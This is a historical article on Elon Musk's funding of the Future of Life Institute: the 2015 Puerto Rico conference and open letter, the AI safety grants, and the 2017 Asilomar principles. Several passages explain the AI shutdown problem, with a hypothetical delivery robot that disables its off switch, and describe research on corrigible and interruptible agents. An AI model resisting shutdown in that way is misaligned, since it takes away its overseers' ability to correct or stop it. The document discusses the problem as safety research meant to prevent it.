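# Elon Musk's funding of the Future of Life Institute and its AI conferences

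## The Puerto Rico conference and the 2015 open letter

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe. FLI was a volunteer-run US nonprofit less than a year old, and the sum was very large for a field in which only a handful of people then worked full time. The pledge followed a private conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter that many leading AI researchers signed. The research topics attached to the letter became the guidelines for the grants.

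### FLI and its field in 2014

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher at Boston University. (The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives the date as May 2014, the month of the launch event at MIT.) They were worried about existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and at first their concern was not limited to AI. Tallinn had already co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and CSER reported from the launch that FLI's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding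 life". The launch panel discussed personal genetics as well as AI. Tegmark was motivated more by AI. According to the study guide SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book describes how the thought of machines replacing people altogether distressed him during a visit to the Science Museum in London, and how he resolved to put his effort into FLI and AI safety.

AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them, hardly existed as a field in 2014. Computer scientists had long studied how to prove programs correct and keep intruders out of them, but few applied this work to AI that might one day match people across most intellectual tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) or far exceed them at nearly all (superintelligence). Those who thought about such machines worked mostly at small institutes: CSER, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's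 Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) says its staff had been trying since early 2013 to create a research field around the technical side of the problem.

Nate Soares of MIRI estimated that fewer than five people were working full time in mid-2014 on "alignment", the task of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. His figure comes from MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), a post that led into a fundraising drive, and it excludes people doing related work on reliability or security. Even if the true number was five times as high, the field was very small.

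Musk's warnings that year drew on Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer. Around the start of August, Musk referred to the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported the remark. In October he told an MIT symposium that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon". The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* was about the first of these remarks. Fortune (2014) reported that he also wanted an international regulatory framework for the technology.

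By January 2015 Musk had a seat on FLI's scientific advisory board. So did the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actor Morgan Freeman, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015). Musk was also on CSER's advisory board. He therefore already knew FLI when he gave it money, but he was not an AI researcher, which his critics in the field would soon emphasize.

### Four days in San Juan

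FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal was to find research directions that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Tegmark wrote in his book that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working".

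About 80 people attended, according to the Future of Life Institute's review of the year, while Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts the number of researchers at roughly 70. The scientific organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had bought a year earlier, along with Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Thomas Dietterich, president of AAAI, the leading scientific society in AI, sat on a panel about law and ethics with Google's general counsel. Economists came to talk about jobs. People working on existential risk also attended, including Bostrom, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

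FLI invited no reporters and gave the press no notice of the meeting. It also applied Chatham House rules, which in FLI's version meant that nobody would share a participant's talk or statements without permission. (The usual rule is looser: people may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it.)

The organisers kept the most contentious subject for Sunday afternoon. Speakers that morning discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. The organisers deferred all questions about what such machines might then do to a four o'clock session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves rapidly and repeatedly. The four speakers were Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

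Musk's remarks at the conference have stayed private. FLI linked to slides from the other three speakers but not from him, and Soares does not report what he said in his lengthy account of the meeting. Soares does write that Musk made the gift because he was impressed by how fast AI researchers were turning to the problem. According to FLI's review of the year, Musk announced the $10 million at the end of the conference, some days before the public heard of it.

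As far as these accounts show, Musk did not pay for the conference itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER and attended the conference, names Tallinn as the funder in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An earlier version of his article, at the Cambridge humanities centre CRASSH, attributes the money to "CSER's Jaan Tallinn". FLI's version attributes it to "FLI and CSER's Jaan Tallinn", which could mean Tallinn alone, with both his affiliations, or Tallinn and FLI together. The conference programme credits Tallinn, FLI and CSER jointly with "funding and organizational support".

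Soares called the atmosphere "electric". He had arrived expecting objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but he described a consensus forming quickly that there were hard problems ahead and that people should work on them together. The participants agreed that certain research was worth doing, but not on how much danger there was. Selman, who had shared the Sunday session with Musk, told Popular Science later that month that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". Both he and Soares signed FLI's letter.

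### What the signatories asked for

The letter, given in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mild. The signatories argued that AI was progressing steadily and that its effects on society would grow, because once a technique makes money, even small improvements attract more investment. They wrote that the benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty. They therefore recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

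The letter's strongest warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls". It does not contain the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories did not propose a ban, a pause or a law, and they did not forecast when AI might reach any particular level. Musk had called for regulation three months earlier, but the letter does not. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), which found the letter "rather modest", quotes an earlier joint article in which four other signatories warned more bluntly that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

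A document attached to the letter gave the details, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Much of it concerns ordinary near-term problems. The economics section covers which jobs machines will take, in what order, and what governments could do for the people who lose out. The section on law and ethics covers privacy, autonomous weapons and liability. They point out that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the US, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks.

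The computer science falls under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets a formal specification. The proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can do harm because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. Validity covers these failures. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will satisfy its instructions by dumping and cleaning up the same dirt indefinitely. The designer should have specified a clean floor. Security is about keeping outsiders from manipulating a system. Control is about whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

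The long-term half of the document revisits the same four headings for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagreed widely about whether anyone would build such systems, and Russell and colleagues did not try to settle the question. They argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

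The main control problem for Russell and colleagues is shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible by evening. At noon it has 40 left, and there is an even chance that the staff will switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise its expected deliveries by 20, so a robot that picks the highest-scoring action will do so if it can. It needs no survival instinct or hostility to the staff, because staying on is useful for nearly any task. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist shutdown or alteration in this way, and how to build one was an open question in 2015. Russell and colleagues thought work on it looked "tractable and useful", and suggested that researchers might design utility functions (the scores by which a system ranks outcomes) or decision processes that give it no reason to avoid being switched off.

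### Signatures, headlines and objections

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, the date of its notice *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015). (FLI's current page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, probably because FLI relaunched its website that month.) According to FLI, nearly everyone at the conference had signed by the time it ended. The Register counted more than 150 names on 12 January, and the total has since reached 11,251. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks was behind much of the progress the letter describes. Musk is thirty-seventh on the list, after Tallinn and thirty-five people from AI research and industry.

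By signing the open letter, Musk endorsed the view that this research was important and could begin at once. Signing did not commit Tesla or SpaceX to anything, or Musk to giving money. FLI's letter of July 2015, which Musk also signed, went further and called for a ban on autonomous weapons (Huddleston, 2015, *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*).

Much of the press nevertheless covered the January letter as a warning about killer robots. The Register ran its story under the words "Rise of the Machines" and joked about enslavement in the subheading. After Musk's pledge, The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. A writer at Popular Science harshly criticized the coverage, accusing CNET and the BBC of misrepresenting a dry document and padding their stories with old quotations from Musk and Hawking instead of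 calling someone who had worked on it.

Several AI researchers thought the alarm was premature, including some who had signed the letter. One was Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his view that the popular dystopian picture "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a system can be very good at solving problems without having a will of its own. This is a fair criticism of films, but it has less force against the shutdown example, because the robot there needs only a task and the means to act on it.

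Selman told Popular Science that researchers with decades in the field had learned that a problem's difficulty can grow exponentially with its size, so more computing power does not bring a matching growth in ability. An AAAI panel he co-chaired in 2008–09 had likewise reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", though its members still wanted more research. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that, by most expert opinion, human-level general AI was at least decades away, and possibly centuries. Selman thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, though they have since become both.

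The organisers answered the headlines by playing down the alarm. Krakovna told Popular Science that FLI wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people", and Selman said the letter was partly meant to calm the public. Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI" and wrote that making AI's impact beneficial was simply their duty as researchers. But FLI's message was not consistent. In May, *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) addressed the complaint that only celebrities were worried, and pointed readers to blogger Scott Alexander's survey of prominent AI researchers' views on the risks.

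Days after the letter came out, Musk announced his $10 million donation in a video and spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur", which made it hard to keep describing the letter in reassuring terms. The Popular Science writer added a note to his article conceding that he had either underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence or underestimated how worried Musk was. Musk saw no conflict between his fears and the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in a statement carried by the robotics site Robohub, adding that he agreed with them.

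## The $10 million pledge and the research it paid for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced Musk's pledge on 15 January 2015. Musk's stated reason was that leading AI researchers had called safety research important. FLI later presented this as cause and effect, writing in its July press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, that "seeing that widespread agreement" in the open letter moved him to start the programme.

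The dates fit this account only loosely. Musk announced the gift at the conference, almost a week before FLI published the letter, so he was not reacting to the public list of signatories, though he had probably watched most of the people in the room sign. He already advised both FLI and CSER, so he hardly needed persuading that AI was dangerous. The conference more likely persuaded him that respectable researchers would accept the money and use it well.

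### The 2015 competition

FLI called for proposals that same month. It offered about $6 million to researchers at universities and other nonprofits, for projects of up to three years starting in September. Individuals or small teams could apply for project grants, and larger groups could apply to found a centre for policy and forecasting. FLI limited overhead, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15 percent.

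Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). AI experts screened the initial proposals, FLI invited applicants with the better ones to submit full versions, and a review panel chose the winners in late June. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who would share about $7 million, roughly a fifteenth of the amount requested.

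Between the two stages, FLI encouraged finalists to request smaller budgets. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces an email in which FLI told them to expect "a much higher success rate for $250k projects than for $500k projects", and an even higher rate at $100,000. The awards fit this guidance, with a median project grant of about $130,000 and only three of the 32 above $250,000.

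Musk's money came with the condition that FLI pay it out evenly, $2 million in each of three years. This made it hard to fund short projects without leaving money unspent. If all the projects started together, the first year's $2 million would limit how many FLI could fund. Each dollar of it spent on a one-year project would leave a dollar unspent in each of the next two years, and each dollar spent on a two-year project would leave a dollar unspent in the third. If FLI had picked $500,000 worth of one-year projects, it could have paid out at most $5 million of the $6 million.

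Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, encouraged applicants with short projects to spread them over more years, and many agreed. It also contributed $1,186,000, which FLI could use for the shorter projects. Its staff had read the initial proposals with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded. In May they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the June panel meeting, they set the final sum to cover every proposal the panel had put in its strongest group.

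About a sixth of the $7 million therefore did not come from Musk, though at least one news article, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), counted the whole sum as part of his gift.

### Who won

The awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million. These ten give an idea of the spread:

| Recipient | Award | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | $1,500,000 | A research centre on AI strategy and policy |
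| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | Getting machines to learn human values |
| Francesca Rossi, Padua | $275,000 | Ethical limits on systems that make group decisions |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Detecting when an AI system will fail |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Aligning superintelligence with human interests |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000 | Recognizing unfamiliar situations |
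| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Workshops on controlling autonomous machines |
| Heather Roff, Denver | $136,918 | Human control of autonomous weapons |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | $50,000 | Human oversight of AI without constant supervision |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | $49,310 | AI Impacts, a forecasting project |

More than a fifth of the money went to a joint grant for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the grant as worth £1 million.

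When Musk made the pledge, CSER (2015) said that most of the money would go to technical AI research. Judging by the project titles, about 60 percent of it did. Dietterich's project was about what he called "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers never anticipated. His system would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then look for the best remaining one. Christiano wanted a system to do what its operator would have decided if asked. The operator would not have to approve every step, but the approach fails if the system predicts the operator's decision wrongly or if the task is too complicated for the operator to judge.

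The winners and the organisers overlapped a good deal. Russell had co-written the research priorities on which FLI based the competition. So had Daniel Dewey, who then helped FLI run the competition while he was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, where the largest award went. GiveWell disclosed Dewey's position and also that two of its own analysts shared a house with MIRI's director, Nate Soares. Some of this overlap was unavoidable because the field was so small. Open Philanthropy, which was not very independent itself, thought that the panel had judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety groups.

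### The 2018 round

FLI opened its next competition in December 2017, this time only for work relevant to AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), the field had grown considerably since 2015, but many of the new groups and funders focused on problems with existing kinds of AI. FLI also warned against "fishing for money", or passing off an ordinary research programme as safety work.

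Competition was stiffer than before, with 181 teams asking for $47 million and ten of them sharing $2 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report*. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners. The two largest awards, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe at Yale, for a programme on how governments and companies might govern advanced AI, and to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. Hutter had developed a mathematical theory of an ideally general agent, but it could not properly model an agent that is part of the world it acts in, or keep such an agent's exploration safe. He wanted to extend the theory to do both.

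Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 to learn many people's differing preferences by asking them to compare options. At Teesside University, The Anh Han received $224,747 to model an AI race with evolutionary game theory and find out which rewards and penalties would make competitors comply with safety rules.

Owain Evans at Oxford, who had also won a grant in 2015, received $225,000 to test iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal for how a person could supervise an AI system that is better at the task than they are. The person splits a hard question into pieces, gives them to the previous version of the system and combines the answers. Together, the person and that version are slow but more capable than the person alone, and they oversee the next version. The proposal depends on whether people can break difficult reasoning into small, mostly independent parts.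 The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* describes the team's plan to test this by having people stand in for the AI, each working on a fragment of the problem.

### Following the money

Of the $10 million Musk pledged, about $6 million was for the 2015 round and $2 million was for the 2018 round, which Conn counts as part of the original pledge. That leaves about $2 million not assigned to either round. The 37 individual awards from 2015 add up to $6.7 million, less than the $7.1 million in FLI's own summary. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's share from the $6.7 million leaves about $5.5 million from Musk. By that count, the unassigned part of the pledge is closer to $2.5 million.

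In July 2015, FLI planned to spend "the remaining $4M" on whichever areas emerged as most promising, and the 2018 round used half of it. In its annual reports for 2015, 2016 and 2018, FLI thanks Musk for his generosity but does not give a running total of what he had paid or account for the other half.

It is also unclear how Musk's money reached the grant programme, although the way it was paid out is known. FLI made the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charitable account in which the sponsoring organisation legally controls the money and others recommend where it should go. FLI picked the winners and the fund paid their institutions.

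Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* attributes a $10 million gift in 2015 to Musk's private foundation, which is hard to reconcile with the foundation's tax filings. Coren (2020), in *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, calculated from the filings that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015. That is about $6.9 million in total, less than the supposed single gift, and the foundation's assets had dropped to $57,000 in 2015. Musk may have paid the first instalments himself or through some other fund. Later ones could have come from donor-advised funds, which can pass on gifts anonymously. His foundation put $50 million into two such funds after he gave it Tesla shares in 2016.

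The yearly totals from FLI's tax returns, listed in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show contributions of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million in every year from 2015 to 2019, then under $0.5 million in 2020. This would fit Musk paying $2 million a year for five years, but that is only a guess, since the totals do not identify donors and Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others were also giving. FLI still had $2.4 million at the end of 2020, close to the missing amount, but the totals do not show whose money it was.

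The tax returns do not match FLI's own account for 2015 either. FLI reported spending $2.9 million that year, while its return shows expenses of $1.7 million. The difference almost exactly matches Open Philanthropy's grant, which may have gone directly into the donor-advised fund rather than through FLI's accounts. For 2016 and 2018 the figures roughly agree.

### From grants to results

By the end of 2016 the grantees had published more than 40 papers and run 15 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), which lists each paper under a grant recipient. The list shows what the grantees worked on, but it is weaker evidence of what the grants caused. Most projects started around September 2015, and the list includes two 2015 papers by Evans and his colleagues, so some of the work was probably already under way. Other papers on the list are only loosely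 related to safety. The institute included one on counting the solutions to logical formulas because it might make probabilistic reasoning more robust.

Two of the papers are directly relevant to the shutdown problem from the research priorities. FLI lists "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, under Russell's grant. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which they receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot therefore does best by learning what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it.

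A robot that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to let people stop it. The delivery robot might think there is a 60 percent chance that carrying on is worth 10 points to the staff and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. If it disables its switch and carries on, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it lets the staff decide, and they stop it only when it is doing harm, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The argument fails if the staff make bad decisions or if the robot becomes wrongly certain of what they want. Russell later centred his 2019 book *Human Compatible* on this approach.

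Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau wrote the other paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents", which FLI lists under Bostrom's grant. A system that learns by trial and error may score less whenever someone interrupts it, and so learn to avoid interruptions. Armstrong and Orseau described a way to make it disregard the interruptions in its training data, so that it neither seeks nor avoids them. FLI was pleased that the paper had a co-author at Google DeepMind, because this helped make concern about controlling AI respectable.

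Grace's award was much smaller, and it is easier to see what it bought. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that it would pay for another year of the project. Together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, the award was enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little extra for workshops and the website. Grace became known for her surveys of AI researchers, but the award funded the project in general, not any particular survey.

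Wallach's workshops have the best-documented link to the pledge, because participants described it at a 2018 panel, which the Carnegie Council published that year as *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*. Wallach had noticed in Puerto Rico that the AI researchers did not know the people who had long studied machine ethics, engineering accidents and how human operators work with complex machines. He used the grant to bring them together for workshops over three years at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. Rossi, who took part, remembered spending almost a full day discussing what the next generation of digital assistants might do to people's lives. Assessing his own project, Wallach judged that its modest first goal, getting these people to hear from one another, had "clearly been achieved".

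### How much difference it made

Two million dollars a year was a lot of money for this field in 2015. It would pay for 20 researchers at $100,000 each, when Soares had counted fewer than five people working full time on alignment a year earlier. The comparison is rough, since the grants also paid for economists, lawyers and conferences, and many grantees worked on safety only part of the time. Open Philanthropy considered the competition the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. It valued supporting such a competition as well as the research itself, and worried that rejection might discourage talented applicants from working on AI safety later.

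Open Philanthropy praised the speed with which FLI had organised the conference, the quality of the proposals and the panel's decisions. It published this assessment in August 2015, after FLI staff had reviewed the text and before most of the projects had begun. It could therefore praise how FLI gave the money away, but not yet what the money produced. Open Philanthropy thought the biggest risk was that the research would turn out not to be useful. It also saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, which was an odd concern given that Musk, the programme's main donor, was calling for regulation.

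Open Philanthropy also complained that the schedule was too compressed and that some applicants did not know which topics were eligible or whether they were supposed to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities. When it read the initial proposals, it found fewer very strong ones than FLI had implied, which it attributed to FLI's double role as a partner and a fundraiser.

The small budgets may have done the most harm. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering dropping out because the likely grant did not justify the work of applying. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two stages, and Open Philanthropy never learned why. It thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented, and suspected that the budgets were part of the reason. The list of awards supports the first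 point, since only one of the 32 project titles mentions deep networks: Fuxin Li's "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong", at Georgia Tech, for $121,642. This was a serious gap because neural networks have since come to dominate AI, although some work on other methods, such as learning human preferences, did not depend on any one kind of system.

Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. This weakens the case for individual grants more than the case for the pledge. Russell and Dietterich were established professors who could apply to other funders. But Musk was the competition's only funder until Open Philanthropy joined, and without his money the other applicants would have had no competition to enter.

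## The 2017 Asilomar conference and its principles

In January 2017, FLI held a workshop for its grant winners at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Most of their projects had begun about sixteen months earlier. Immediately after the workshop, FLI held a larger conference there, Beneficial AI 2017, whose participants agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Musk helped pay for the conference, spoke on its superintelligence panel and signed the principles, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of them.

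Geneticists had met in the same place in 1975 to discuss whether their work might harm the world, as Metz (2018) recalled in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. The US government issued guidelines for genetic experiments after that meeting, whereas the AI researchers settled for something much looser.

### The workshop and the conference

The grantees gave their talks on 4 and 5 January, according to the schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017). Russell, Rossi and Evans spoke about getting machines to learn human values, and Dietterich and Liang spoke about systems that detect when they are uncertain. A "red team" panel including Yudkowsky and Amodei discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

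The conference proper opened that evening and ended at lunchtime on 8 January. Friday was mostly about jobs and the economy, Saturday afternoon was about superintelligence, and Sunday was mostly about law and ethics. The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, thought this order was clever. He joked in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that attendees could tell their friends they were going to hear about unemployment, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be in the area.

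The *FLI December 2017 Newsletter* (2017) put attendance at over 200, but FLI's list of attendees has only about 155 names. They include Larry Page of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which Musk had helped create in 2015.

Alexander described the meeting as partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One speaker told the story of a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Participants also talked about the lucrative grants they had won. Alexander thought all this was very effective at convincing people that everyone agreed the research was valuable, whether or not everyone did.

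FLI thanked five sponsors: the investor Alexander Tamas; the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre based at MIT; Tallinn; Open Philanthropy; and Musk. The list gives no amounts, so the size of Musk's contribution is unknown. It is also unclear whether the money came from his $10 million pledge. GiveWell described the pledge as paying for a grant programme, and Future of Life Institute's *Finances* credits Musk with funding the grants without mentioning conferences, which suggests a separate gift. But about $2 million of the pledge was left over after the two grant rounds, and a workshop for grantees would have been a natural use for some of it. It is not clear whether Musk sponsored or attended FLI's next conference in the series, Beneficial AGI 2019, in Puerto Rico.

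### Musk on the superintelligence panel

Musk's remarks in Puerto Rico had stayed private. At Asilomar, FLI again asked participants not to report what others said, but it posted videos of speakers who agreed to this, including Musk's panel, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?" Tegmark moderated the panel. The other panellists were Hassabis, Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell, Selman, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the author Sam Harris.

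Tegmark first asked whether superintelligence was possible. Each panellist said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No". Metz reported that the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought it was possible and very dangerous. When Tegmark asked whether it would happen, Bostrom said "probably", and Harris could imagine only a catastrophe or some other world-changing event preventing it, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*.

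The panel disagreed more about speed. Musk said that once an AI was as smart as the most inventive human, it might overtake all of humanity combined within "a matter of days". Most of the others expected the step to take years, according to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), whose writer thought Musk was playing to the crowd. Selman doubted that there would be one clear threshold, because AI would overtake people in some areas well before others. The speed matters because people could notice and correct mistakes if the step took years, but safeguards would have to work the first time if it took days.

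Musk said, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." He therefore wanted to work out what a good world with superintelligence would look like, and Big Think reported that he named two conditions for it. One was a fast connection between brains and computers. Musk argued that people with phones are already cyborgs of a sort, but that they get information out of their heads very slowly because they have to type with their fingers, or "meat sticks". A direct link to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would let them keep up with the machines. The other condition was that anyone who wanted AI could have it, because otherwise a small group might use it to become dictators. Musk quoted Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, on freedom as "the distribution of power".

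Neither condition deals with the control problem described in FLI's research priorities. A fast link might help a person follow what an AI is doing, but it would not give the AI better goals. Wide access guards against a monopoly, but it also gives the technology to people who would misuse it.

Bostrom's remarks were almost the opposite of Musk's second condition. According to a rough transcript in the Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, he hoped for a slow transition but doubted it would happen, because being first brings such a large advantage. He thought the best chance was for the leading developer to be far enough ahead to slow down for a few months. He added that this might be an argument for keeping AI restricted and in few hands.

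Hassabis wanted the leading developers to agree on safety procedures and suggested they might even spend three years verifying a system before going further. He expected such coordination to be hard, especially between governments. Kurzweil objected that technical work could not be enough, since even a perfectly safe AI would do harm under a totalitarian government.

One panellist also called for regulation, admitting that regulators are "a bit of a buzz kill" but arguing that AI was a public risk like aircraft, cars, drugs and food. The transcript has no name beside this passage. The speaker mentioned dealing with regulators all the time, which fits Musk much better than any other panellist, and Musk had called for regulation as early as 2014.

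A month later, at a summit in Dubai, Musk repeated his idea of merging with machines (Fortune, 2017). Within a few months he had unveiled Neuralink, a start-up with $100 million in funding, to build the brain connection he had recommended at Asilomar. This gave him a business interest in his own solution, though he also seems to have believed in it.

### How the participants chose the principles

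According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began with existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They listed the many views they found on how to manage the technology, then merged overlapping ideas into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, improved the wording and added several principles, sometimes producing rival versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 percent supported.

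Alexander attended one of these discussions over lunch and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate platitudes. A Harvard philosophy professor calmly led his table to sensible answers. He heard that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

The high threshold helps explain why the principles are so bland. If all of the roughly 155 people on FLI's list voted, 16 objectors were enough to defeat a principle. A proposal that would have cost a particular company money, or tied it to a particular rule, was therefore unlikely to pass. FLI did not publish the vote for each principle or the proposals that failed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the participants gave up to reach agreement.

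Musk was on neither the scientific organising committee nor the list of local organisers, and FLI does not credit him with any of the wording. He may have answered the surveys, as any attendee could. His documented involvement came afterwards, when he signed the principles and publicised them on Twitter. GeekWire noted that he used his tweets to endorse brain interfaces, which the principles do not directly address.

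### What the principles ask of a company

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists all the principles in three groups. The five "research issues" concern how researchers should work, including their relations with policymakers and with one another. One is that investors in AI should fund research on making it beneficial, as Musk had done, though the principle doesn't specify how much. The thirteen principles on "ethics and values" cover matters such as privacy, human control, the ability to find out why a system caused harm, and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons.

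The last five principles, on "longer-term issues", are the biggest change from the mild 2015 open letter. They mention "catastrophic or existential risks" and systems that improve themselves. In its *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), FLI said its earlier letter "merely spoke in vague terms" and called Asilomar "a milestone in mainstreaming AGI safety". But Etzioni, who sat on a panel at the conference, still told another audience in March 2018 that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists, according to Metz.

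Principle 5 is about races: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Suppose two companies are equally close to building a very powerful system, and proper testing takes six months. If both test, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one tests, it loses. If both care only about winning, each will therefore skip the tests whatever the other does.

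To follow the principle, a company would have to agree on tests with its competitors and delay its product until it passed. It would also need a way to check that the others were doing the same, or the original temptation would return. The signatories did not specify the tests, the checks or a penalty for cheating. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, thought cooperation would first need a shared professional culture. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he pointed out that doctors and lawyers have training requirements, licences and codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer.

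Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. In practice, a company would have to recognise such a system in advance, limit what it could access, test each new version before it built the next, and remain able to stop the process. If Musk was right that the final step could take days, all of this would have to be in place beforehand.

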